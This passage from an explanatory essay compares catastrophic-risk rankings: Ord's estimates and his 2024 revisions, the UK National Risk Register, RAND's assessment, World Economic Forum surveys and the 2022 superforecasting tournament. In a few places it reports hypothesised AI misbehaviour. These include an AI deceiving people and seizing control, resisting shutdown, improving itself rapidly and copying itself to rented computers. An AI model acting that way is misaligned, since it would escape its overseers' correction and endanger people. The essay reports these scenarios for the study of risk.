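| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
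| Supervolcano | – | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| Asteroid (Ord adds comets) | – | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |

The first four risks are in the same order in every column, unless AI is at the very bottom of its 2015 range. But Ord's figure for nuclear war is 20 times the 2015 one, and his figures for engineered pandemics and supervolcanoes are both more than 300 times higher. Only the asteroid figures are close, and there astronomers have counted the objects and plotted their paths. The superforecasters of 2022 also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but put the probability at 0.38%.

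The shared order is weaker evidence than it would be if the three studies were independent. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen or discussed one another's figures. His warning applies here. The Future of Humanity Institute ran the 2008 survey and employed both Armstrong and Ord when the 2015 report came out. Pamlin and Armstrong thanked Ord and Sandberg for their help and used the survey as a source for several risks.

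Copying can also introduce errors. Aird lists the 2015 estimate for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, a hundredth of the published figure, though he marked the entry as unchecked against the original. A reader relying on it would think the report had rated synthetic biology no higher than natural disease.

### Objections to Ord's numbers

Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Taken literally, that means a range of about 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. These ranges overlap, so his top two risks could be in the wrong order, but nuclear war stays well below both. One early reviewer of the table found a factor of three surprisingly narrow for events like these, and the differences between Ord's estimates and those in the 2015 table support that view.

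The reviewer also thought some of the less discussed entries looked high. Ord rated "other environmental damage", such as the loss of biodiversity, as likely as nuclear war and ten times as likely as natural pandemics. The entry that includes nanotechnology is 20 times the figure for nuclear war. It covers five risks, so at least one must be 0.4% or more, four times the figure for nuclear war, but the table does not show which. Ord defended a high figure for unforeseen risks on historical grounds, because people asked a century ago to name today's greatest dangers would have missed most of them. He admitted to Wiblin and colleagues that he had less to say about why the figure should not be higher.

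Aird notes that it is often hard to tell exactly what an estimate covers. Ord's largest estimate, 1 in 10 for AI, is an example. He mainly described an AI system that seizes control against its makers' wishes, but he also mentioned people misusing powerful AI and a slow slide into a world run by machines. His total for AI should be higher than 1 in 10 if that figure leaves those out, and the chance of the scenario he described in most detail must be lower than 1 in 10 if it includes them.

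A deeper disagreement is about what to do when evidence is scarce. Koehler, one of the interviewers, observed that Ord's estimates tend to rise as the risks become less familiar, and asked whether he should start from a low figure and demand strong evidence before raising it. Ord agreed that there was a pattern. A long record can show that a risk is small, and a new technology has no such record. But he rejected the sceptical starting point, which he thought might help scientists guard against false alarms but was no way to reach a realistic probability. He takes an average over all the values he considers possible. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a risk is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average is about 5%, even though the person thinks the risk is probably tiny. (These figures are invented.)

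Koehler replied that this approach might make people worry most about whatever they understand least. Ord accepted that the argument could prove too much without some specific reason for concern. For AI, his reasons were the analogy with human intelligence and the argument that a system pursuing a goal has reasons to deceive people and take control from them. The dispute is therefore about how much those arguments should count when there is hardly any data to test them.

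James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of Ord's book, thought its estimates deserved very little weight. Aird records Fodor's own estimates as 0.05% for unaligned AI and 0.0002% for extinction from an engineered pandemic, which are 200 times and more than 15,000 times lower than Ord's. Anyone who accepted these figures and kept Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war would rank nuclear war above both. Fodor offered the numbers mainly to show how far he disagreed and wrote that they "should not be taken very seriously". His AI estimate covers only one route to catastrophe, and other commenters disputed the inputs to both figures. Thorstad's essay series "Exaggerating the risks" argues more broadly that the published evidence behind several prominent estimates, including some of Ord's, is too thin to support numbers so high.

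Ord admits that his book would not compel anyone to accept the figures, which answers part of this criticism. The table is therefore best read as a record of one well-informed person's beliefs.

### What Ord changed in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For pandemics and AI, he thought some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

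Climate risk fell partly because emissions were no longer following the worst path that climate scientists had modelled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely, but only the first means that the world made itself safer, since the narrower range means that the danger had been smaller all along. In a later exchange, a reader pointed out that the panel now expected serious harm at lower temperatures than before, and Ord agreed that "mixed" might describe climate risk better.

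On nuclear war, Ord pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. The treaty was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again. He expected stockpiles to grow after decades of decline. Larger stockpiles matter for his table because he had rated the risk low partly on the grounds that nobody knew how a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction.

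Funding for preventing nuclear war had fallen at the same time. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field, and experts had to leave for other careers. On the scale 80,000 Hours used in 2017, a 45% loss of funding raises a field's neglectedness score by about half a point, so an extra dollar would do nearly twice as much good even if the chance of war had not changed.

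COVID-19 had given Ord reasons for both hope and concern about pandemics. Several vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected to wait at least two. But health agencies performed worse than he had expected, countries united only briefly, and he was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States then spent on preparing for the next pandemic. Research that makes viruses more dangerous continued much as before. He was encouraged by genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens, and by better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, which would work against both natural and engineered diseases. He worried that language models would help more people learn how to make a biological weapon.

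The leading AI systems had changed in kind since Ord wrote his book. In 2019, they were trained to win games and had no information about human values. By 2024, they were language models trained on a vast amount of text about what people care about, so Ord thought the main problem was now making them care about ethics rather than teaching it to them. They were also not agents by default, so the takeover scenario in his book did not directly apply. However, he expected people to turn them into agents, and developers have since done so on a large scale, which makes this difference less reassuring. Ord saw the new race between some of the world's largest companies as a change for the worse, and the sudden interest of governments as a change for the better. In 2023, 28 governments had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

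Ord gave no new probabilities. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. On that scale, a risk has to roughly triple before its entry changes. The entry for nuclear war would change if the chance of a full-scale war this century rose from 5% to about 16% and the chance that such a war would be permanently ruinous stayed at 2%.

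## Government and business risk registers

Governments and business groups also rank disasters, but they usually look only a few years ahead. Their lists cover much smaller disasters, such as floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The lists seldom include human extinction, the outcome that most concerned Bostrom and Ord.

### How the UK register works

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and covers 95 risks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) sets out the method:

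1. The department responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after ruling out highly unlikely ones.
2. It estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious acts such as terrorism the period is two years, and the estimate weighs the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets.
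3. It scores the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combines these into one impact score.
4. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the scores, and officials then plot each risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact.

Both scores run from 1 to 5. The table shows the likelihood bands, with two of the measures that feed into the impact score.

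| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The first step excludes most of the risks on the earlier lists. For example, a pandemic that kills everyone is a highly unlikely variation, so the department drops it before anyone scores the risk.

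### Pandemics, nuclear war and AI in the 2026 edition

The two highest-ranked risks in the UK's 2026 National Risk Register are a pandemic and a failure of the water supply. The pandemic is given a "catastrophic" impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a pandemic in which half the population falls ill. The government has assumed that 2.5% of cases would be fatal, which comes to roughly 860,000 deaths in a country of about 69 million people.

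If the likelihood stayed at 5–25% in every five-year period, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a century would range from 64% to more than 99%. The lower end is close to the 2008 Oxford survey's 60% estimate for a natural pandemic that kills at least a million people worldwide by 2100.

The register has no separate entry for an engineered pandemic. The nearest entries in the 2025 edition were a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack and the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory. The register rated the attack as also catastrophic but less likely than a pandemic. It gave the laboratory accident a likelihood below 0.2% and the second-lowest impact score.

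Nuclear war appears in the UK register mainly as "nuclear miscalculation". The UK government's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes a limited nuclear conflict between two other states, which starts because one of them wrongly believes that an attack is imminent. The scenario includes famine, caused partly by the effect on the climate, but the impact score mainly reflects harm to Britain, such as higher food prices and more migration. A war that might kill millions of people abroad therefore scores 4 for impact, one below a failure of the water supply. The 2026 matrix puts the likelihood of the nuclear scenario at 1–5%, the same as river flooding and heatwaves, down from 5–25% in 2025.

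The UK's public national risk matrix has no entry for a nuclear attack on Britain. The government's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* mentions a separate nuclear scenario but withholds even the conventional attack's position on the matrix. By contrast, the London Fire Brigade's *Summary of Changes to High and Very High London Risk Register* (2025) rates a nuclear attack by a state as "very high", the same rating it gives a pandemic. A comparison of nuclear war with pandemics based only on the national matrix therefore omits the worst nuclear scenario.

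AI is not on the matrix. The UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security or the economy, and covers it in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance. It considers estimates of probability and impact less effective for such risks. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister pointed to a separate AI risk register, kept by the science and technology department, that includes such scenarios. Nanotechnology was on neither the acute nor the chronic list in 2025.

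### Deaths beyond the top band

The matrix has a more general problem with very large disasters. The top band for deaths starts just above 1,000 and has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same score as one that kills millions. Two invented hazards show how this can reverse a ranking:

| | Severe flood | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in five years | 10% | 0.5% |
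| Deaths if it happens | 2,000 | 5 million |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 2 |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths | 200 | 25,000 |

The flood ranks above the pandemic because it has the same impact score and a higher likelihood score. But the pandemic's expected deaths are 125 times higher.

The cap causes the error. Each band on the matrix is about five times as large as the one below it, so adding the two scores gives a rough measure of expected harm, much as in the scoring system that 80,000 Hours used. With the cap, the flood totals 9 and the pandemic 7. If the death bands continued upwards, each five times as large as the last, 2,000 deaths would still score 5, but five million would score 10. The pandemic would then total 12, three points more than the flood. Each point represents a factor of five, so three points account for the full 125-fold difference.

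The register's actual pandemic scenario avoids this problem only because it is also fairly likely. Its 860,000 deaths are hundreds of times the minimum for the top band, but the excess does not raise its ranking. A rarer and much worse pandemic would rank below it, however many people it killed.

Coarse bands make rankings less reliable even without a cap. Two risks with likelihoods of 5% and 25% can share a cell. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a typical matrix can reliably order only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks. He also found that a matrix can do worse than random ordering when the more frequent hazards are less severe, as is common with disasters.

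The scores can also change abruptly. Water supply failure had the lowest impact score in the 2025 register but the highest in the 2026 edition, where it is one of the country's two highest-ranked risks. The government explained that further analysis had shown much greater effects on essential services than it had expected, which is a good reason to change a score.

### The House of Lords inquiry

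A House of Lords committee examined the system during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its twelve members, including Martin Rees, heard from 85 witnesses and had access to a restricted version of the classified assessment. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee concluded that the assessment was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence that ministers and officials placed in it.

The committee found that the assessment was biased against risks that are unlikely but very severe. The committee also thought that scoring likelihood and impact could mislead people about which risks deserve priority and create a false sense of confidence. The assessment dealt poorly with long-term risks and with failures that spread from one system to another, such as a power cut that stops the water supply. The government kept so much secret that local responders and businesses struggled to get the information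 they needed to prepare.

COVID-19 was the committee's most striking example. Pandemic influenza had been at or near the top of the register for more than a decade, but the 2017 edition underestimated other new infectious diseases, which it projected would cause up to 100 deaths. When the House of Lords (2023) debated the report, the opening speaker put the toll from COVID-19 at 211,000. A better ranking would not have solved the problem, because the government had already ranked pandemics highly and still prepared for the wrong disease.

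The committee recommended moving away from forecasting separate disasters and towards general resilience, the ability to cope with whatever happens. It also wanted ministers and officials to publish more, test their plans more often and undergo an independent audit every year.

The UK's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* described work already under way, including a review of the assessment's methods. The government says that the inquiry informed this review and that the Royal Academy of Engineering challenged its findings. The revised method looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, instead of two, and allows several scenarios for one risk. The government also moved chronic risks into their own assessment. These changes address the complaints about short horizons and single scenarios. But the top band for deaths still begins at 1,000, so the matrix still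 does not distinguish a large disaster from a global catastrophe.

Moving AI to the chronic list also has a drawback, because that category is defined by gradual erosion, and a sudden loss of control over a powerful system would require an emergency response within hours or days. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the register excludes such scenarios by design because it requires a likelihood estimate and looks only a few years ahead. It adds that the classified assessment leaves out risks with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, 0.1% in a century, is right at that limit. His 10% for AI is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so on his figures AI would easily qualify if the government treated it as an acute risk.

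*Are we ready?* (November 2026), a House of Lords report by a second committee five years later, finds the country underprepared and the government apparently complacent. It says most plans still deal with one emergency at a time and do not consider several happening together or one setting off another.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. At their request, a research centre run by the RAND Corporation published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024.

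RAND covered six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It dealt with natural and engineered pandemics together. The law also mentions emerging technologies in general, but RAND did not assess nanotechnology separately.

For each hazard, RAND described what researchers know about its likelihood and consequences, how the risk was changing and how uncertain the evidence was. Besides deaths, it considered effects on ecosystems, the stability of societies and people's ability to meet their needs. RAND found that global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably grow further over the next decade. Human activity was responsible for this, since asteroids and supervolcanoes are about as dangerous as ever. RAND treated AI partly as something that could make other risks worse, for example by helping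 someone develop a pathogen.

RAND did not combine these findings into a single ranking, which would have been hard to do fairly. A ranking would have had to compare measured rates for supervolcanoes with opinions about AI, the problem that Beard and colleagues had found in the academic literature. It would also have had to count deaths from an AI-assisted pandemic under either AI or pandemics, and the same difficulty had already come up with nanotechnology.

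This caution avoids the false precision of a matrix, but it makes RAND's findings less useful to an official who has to divide a budget. The official can learn from them which risks are growing and where the evidence is weak, but not whether the next million dollars should go to pandemics or to AI.

### The World Economic Forum's survey

The best-known business ranking comes from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. It has published a global risks report every year since 2006. In the early editions, the Forum rated the risks with partners including the reinsurer Swiss Re and the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan. It now surveys more than 1,000 people from business, government, universities and civil society. The results show what influential people worry about, since few of the respondents specialise in catastrophic risk.

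The 2006 report, published when many governments feared bird flu, warned that air travel could help a lethal influenza spread. The 2007 edition listed 23 risks, including pandemics, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and dangers from nanotechnology, but not AI. Pandemics ranked fourth for severity, behind a collapse in asset prices, a retreat from globalisation, and wars.

By January 2020, infectious diseases had fallen to tenth for impact and were outside the top ten for likelihood. The Forum had surveyed respondents in late 2019 and published the results as the new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan. Weapons of mass destruction ranked second for impact but were also outside the top ten for likelihood. Nanotechnology no longer had an entry, and AI was one example within a broader entry on the harmful effects of new technology. A year later, after COVID-19 had killed around two million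 people, respondents ranked infectious diseases first for impact.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked people to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. The most common answers were economic confrontation between countries (18%) and armed conflict between states (14%). In the full results, biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and hazards ranked 22nd of 33 risks and infectious diseases 26th, with about 1% each.

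| Risk | 2007, severity | 2020, impact | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics or infectious diseases | 4th of 23 | 10th of 30 | 26th of 33 for the current year |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Outside the top five | 2nd | 22nd for the current year |
| Nanotechnology | Outside the top five | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| AI | Not listed | No separate entry | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |

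The low ranks in 2026 are consistent with respondents thinking a pandemic fairly likely, because each respondent could choose only one risk. If everyone believed that economic confrontation had a 90% chance of causing a crisis and a pandemic had a 30% chance, everyone would choose economic confrontation and pandemics would score zero. A rare disaster will nearly always rank low on this kind of question, however severe it would be.

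For longer periods, the Forum instead asks people to rate the severity of each risk over two years and over ten. AI rose more than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year rankings, from 30th to 5th. It also rose over longer periods in the 2022 tournament.

Attention to pandemics has also faded among the people who prepare companies for disruption. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports that only 3.4% of practitioners named disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years. The national register available to many of them ranks a pandemic as one of the country's two worst risks.

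The World Economic Forum says that its report "does not offer predictions", and the fall and rise of infectious disease in the rankings around 2020 suggests why nobody should read it as a forecast. The survey is more useful as a record of which risks were getting attention, and its long run of editions helps with that.

### Planning for emergencies

National registers can be defended for not ranking risks by expected deaths, because their purpose is to help people prepare for emergencies. The British government describes its scenarios as a representative sample, chosen so that planners can prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of electricity. For example, a hospital that can run for a week without mains power is prepared for a week-long outage whether a storm, a cyber attack or a solar flare causes it.

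This also partly justifies the capped top band. A disaster that kills more than 1,000 people in Britain already needs a national response, and a local fire service would not plan differently if the figure were five million. Emergency planners can also do little about human extinction once it is under way. The measures that would help most, such as arms control or safer laboratories, have to be taken earlier, usually by other departments.

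The defence is weaker when a ministry or a newspaper treats the matrix as a list of national priorities. The government encourages this by saying its scale allows "like-for-like comparison between risks". The defence also depends on different disasters having similar consequences. Britain's influenza planners assumed that preparations for one respiratory disease would largely suit another, but they did not allow for a virus that people could pass on before they felt ill.

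AI may stretch the assumption further. Mengesha and colleagues propose listing the capabilities a government would need in many different AI crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. If a model copied itself to rented computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down. In a small pilot, the researchers judged that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis involving AI, but were much less ready for a loss of control over AI or for a small group using AI to seize power. The detailed results are tentative because the researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, most of them with one or two raters.

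## The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2021, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the first superforecasters, applied for a grant to ask a large group of people about catastrophic risks. Little similar work existed, and in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalled finding Ord's table of his own beliefs, a few think-tank reports, and a conference survey that people had answered very quickly. These sources were also hard to compare because they defined the disasters so differently.

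The grant led to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The organisers gave 169 people the same definitions and deadlines, had them argue for four months, and closed the forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also wanted to know whether argument would bring people who disagreed closer together, but it mostly did not.

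### Participants and stages

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Hadshar swaps these two numbers). Eighty-eight of the superforecasters answered the main AI questions. The largest group of experts, 32 people, worked on AI. Others specialised in biology, nuclear weapons or climate change, and 15 studied long-run risks in general.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
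2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and made its final changes.

Every participant had to forecast the main risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answer a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as spending on AI. The organisers had spent about six months writing definitions, some of them three pages long. They asked for reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and the teams wrote up the best case for their median forecast and the arguments for higher and lower ones. The explanations came to more than five million words.

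### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For short-range questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

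For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, because a bonus for being right about 2100 would arrive too late to motivate anyone. Each participant gave their own forecast and predicted separately what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The closer these two predictions were to the groups' actual answers, the higher the participant's score.

The idea is that someone trying to guess a careful group's conclusion has to weigh the evidence as that group would. This works only if the group is well chosen. Karger pointed out that people asked to predict a random New Yorker's view of a complicated question might answer 50%.

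Karger and his collaborators had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions with known answers. They offered one group no reward for accuracy, paid a second for predicting the outcomes, and paid a third for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one.

One weakness is that reciprocal scoring rewards people for matching a group even when they think the group is wrong. In an invented example, someone who puts a risk at 10% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5% earns more by predicting 0.5%. The tournament avoided this problem by asking separately for each person's own forecast, but it did not pay for that forecast. Hadshar describes the results as the first public forecasts of AI extinction risk from superforecasters with an incentive to be accurate. According to Karger,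 however, the headline figures are mainly the unpaid forecasts. Participants still had good reasons to think hard about the questions.

The organisers also gave cash prizes for persuasion. Team members voted for the colleagues whose comments and explanations had helped them most.

### The forecasts

The superforecasters' final medians were as follows.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
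|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

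The experts gave higher figures for every risk that people cause. The expert figures for AI are the medians of the AI experts, and those for nuclear weapons are the medians of the nuclear experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* is the source of the nuclear medians.

| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
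| Extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%. The experts' median estimates for any cause by the same date were 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but less likely to cause extinction. The experts ranked AI first for both outcomes by 2100. For a catastrophe by 2030, however, they ranked nuclear weapons first, with a probability nearly three times that for AI. Their forecasts for 2050 put AI ahead of nuclear weapons.

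Like the superforecasters, the experts thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to cause human extinction. Their figures imply a chance of one in four for an AI catastrophe and about one in fifteen for a nuclear one. Unlike the superforecasters, they also thought AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100, so they ranked it above nuclear weapons for both catastrophe and extinction.

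The superforecasters' ranking of pathogens reversed in the same way. They thought a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity, but an engineered pathogen more than five times as likely to cause extinction. They also rated nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord ranked these two risks in the opposite order, rating engineered pandemics more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause permanent ruin.

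### Where the pathogen figures came from

The forecasts for catastrophe and extinction from pathogens came from a separate survey after the tournament. The organisers and their funders feared that written arguments about how a disease could kill billions of people might inspire someone to cause such an outbreak. They therefore asked only for numbers, once before the tournament and once after it. Teams discussed the AI and nuclear forecasts but not these.

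Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey, half as many as had completed the first. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from engineered and natural pathogens together was 1.01%, about 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. The experts' figures for AI and nuclear extinction were only seven or eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was therefore largest for pathogens, although the gap in percentage points was largest for AI. With seven respondents, however, the median is one person's answer, and a few more replies could have moved it a long way.

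Williams adds that every group in the tournament considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians fit this claim, but the specialists' figures for their own fields do not, since the biorisk experts gave 1.01% and the nuclear experts 0.55%. A ranking made from experts' answers about their own fields combines the views of different people, so it may not match the order any one of them would give. For nuclear catastrophe, the choice of experts made no difference, as nuclear experts and experts in other fields both gave 8% by 2100.

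The main tournament did include questions about smaller biological disasters, and the teams argued about those in detail. Most teams estimated the historical rate of pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of such a disaster by 2100 would be about 20% to 24%. Most forecasters gave lower estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance, though they also mentioned faster travel and ageing populations as reasons for higher ones.

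Many forecasters doubted that a state would deliberately attack with biological weapons, because it could not aim them and had alternatives. Others thought these weapons might appeal to countries without nuclear weapons or to groups that wanted to kill everyone.

The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory escapes and for attacks by states and other groups, so their disagreement about the overall danger is puzzling. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have related their overall forecast to the specific ways a disaster could happen. The experts may also have been considering a risk those questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If so, some of the biological risk they estimated is also AI risk, and a ranking that lists the two separately counts it twice.

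The two groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids and other non-human causes, putting the chance that these cause extinction by 2100 at around 0.004%. Karger took this agreement as evidence that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. These risks have a long record, unlike the ones the groups disagreed about.

### Dividing extra money and researchers

The organisers also asked participants how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers able to work in any field. They asked this question both before and after the tournament, as they did the questions about an additional $10,000 and about $50 billion in a world with no existing spending.

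Two groups each answered three questions in two surveys, and AI received the largest share in eleven of the twelve results. The exception was the $50 billion question in the survey after the tournament, where the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI.

Both groups gave AI its smallest share on the $50 billion question, which fits Hadshar's suggestion that participants saw AI as underfunded at the margin. But before the tournament, the superforecasters had put AI first even on that question, so the difference between extra and total spending cannot fully explain their answers. Some may also have cared most about extinction, and they considered AI the biggest extinction risk by 2100.

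Forecasters agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Those who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and those who put it at 3% would both have assigned the next few researchers to work on AI.

### Arguments about AI

The two groups disagreed less about how capable AI would become than about its consequences. The experts' median forecast for when an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, would exist was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

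Participants who thought the risk was low expected AI progress to slow or regulators to restrict dangerous systems. They also expected people to see the danger of putting AI in charge of anything critical, and safety research to keep growing. They argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because people would fight back and millions live in remote places, where an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. This last argument applies mainly to extinction, since an AI system could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching any remote community.

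Participants who thought the risk from AI was high expected people to hand control to AI systems because they would be much more efficient. They argued that safety research was falling behind, and that a system pursuing a goal might act first to prevent its own shutdown or use up resources that people need to live. They also argued that a system might improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond, and that a hostile one would need to succeed only once. They suggested that it might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or "nanobots", so their figures for AI include some of the danger from nanotechnology.

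After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as much as that would. The first row below gives the respondents' forecasts without assuming AGI by 2070. It differs from the medians above because it covers the people who answered this later survey.

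| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row, six times in the second and a little over twice in the third, so much of the disagreement seems to be about when the danger would come. The comparison is rough, because the later questions were about extinction but did not define it closely or specify that AI must be the cause.

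### Why so few people changed their minds

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% during the tournament, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap between the medians shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

Karger did not put much weight even on this movement. The participants had talked to one another, so their forecasts were not independent, and news about AI safety may have affected the experts during those months. Some participants also dropped out, including 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters according to a commenter on the institute's announcement. If the most worried experts left early, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thought the people who left would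 probably not have changed their views much, and considered the final medians representative of what the whole group would have said.

Karger thought some of the participants' conversations were excellent, but that others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one exchange he watched, an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the two got no further. In other exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that a colleague had missed, and the colleague revised their forecast.

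Several participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waited more than a week for comments, by which time the details were no longer fresh in memory. Team members knew one another mostly as anonymous usernames. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls to find out where people disagreed.

Karger and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that months of shared arguments may have done little to bring the participants closer together because people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. If the participants had weighed faint clues about the distant future impartially, their views should have converged. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated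 how worried other participants were.

That evidence is suggestive, but it is also consistent with AI becoming dangerous only after 2030, in which case a worried person would have no reason to make unusual short-range forecasts. Anyone with an extreme opinion may also overestimate how many people share it, whether or not the opinion is correct.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. They may have seen the world as fragile in general, or expected AI to make other disasters more likely. General pessimism raises a person's estimates more than it changes their order, so two people can disagree greatly about the chance of extinction and still rank its causes similarly.

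### The 2023 follow-up

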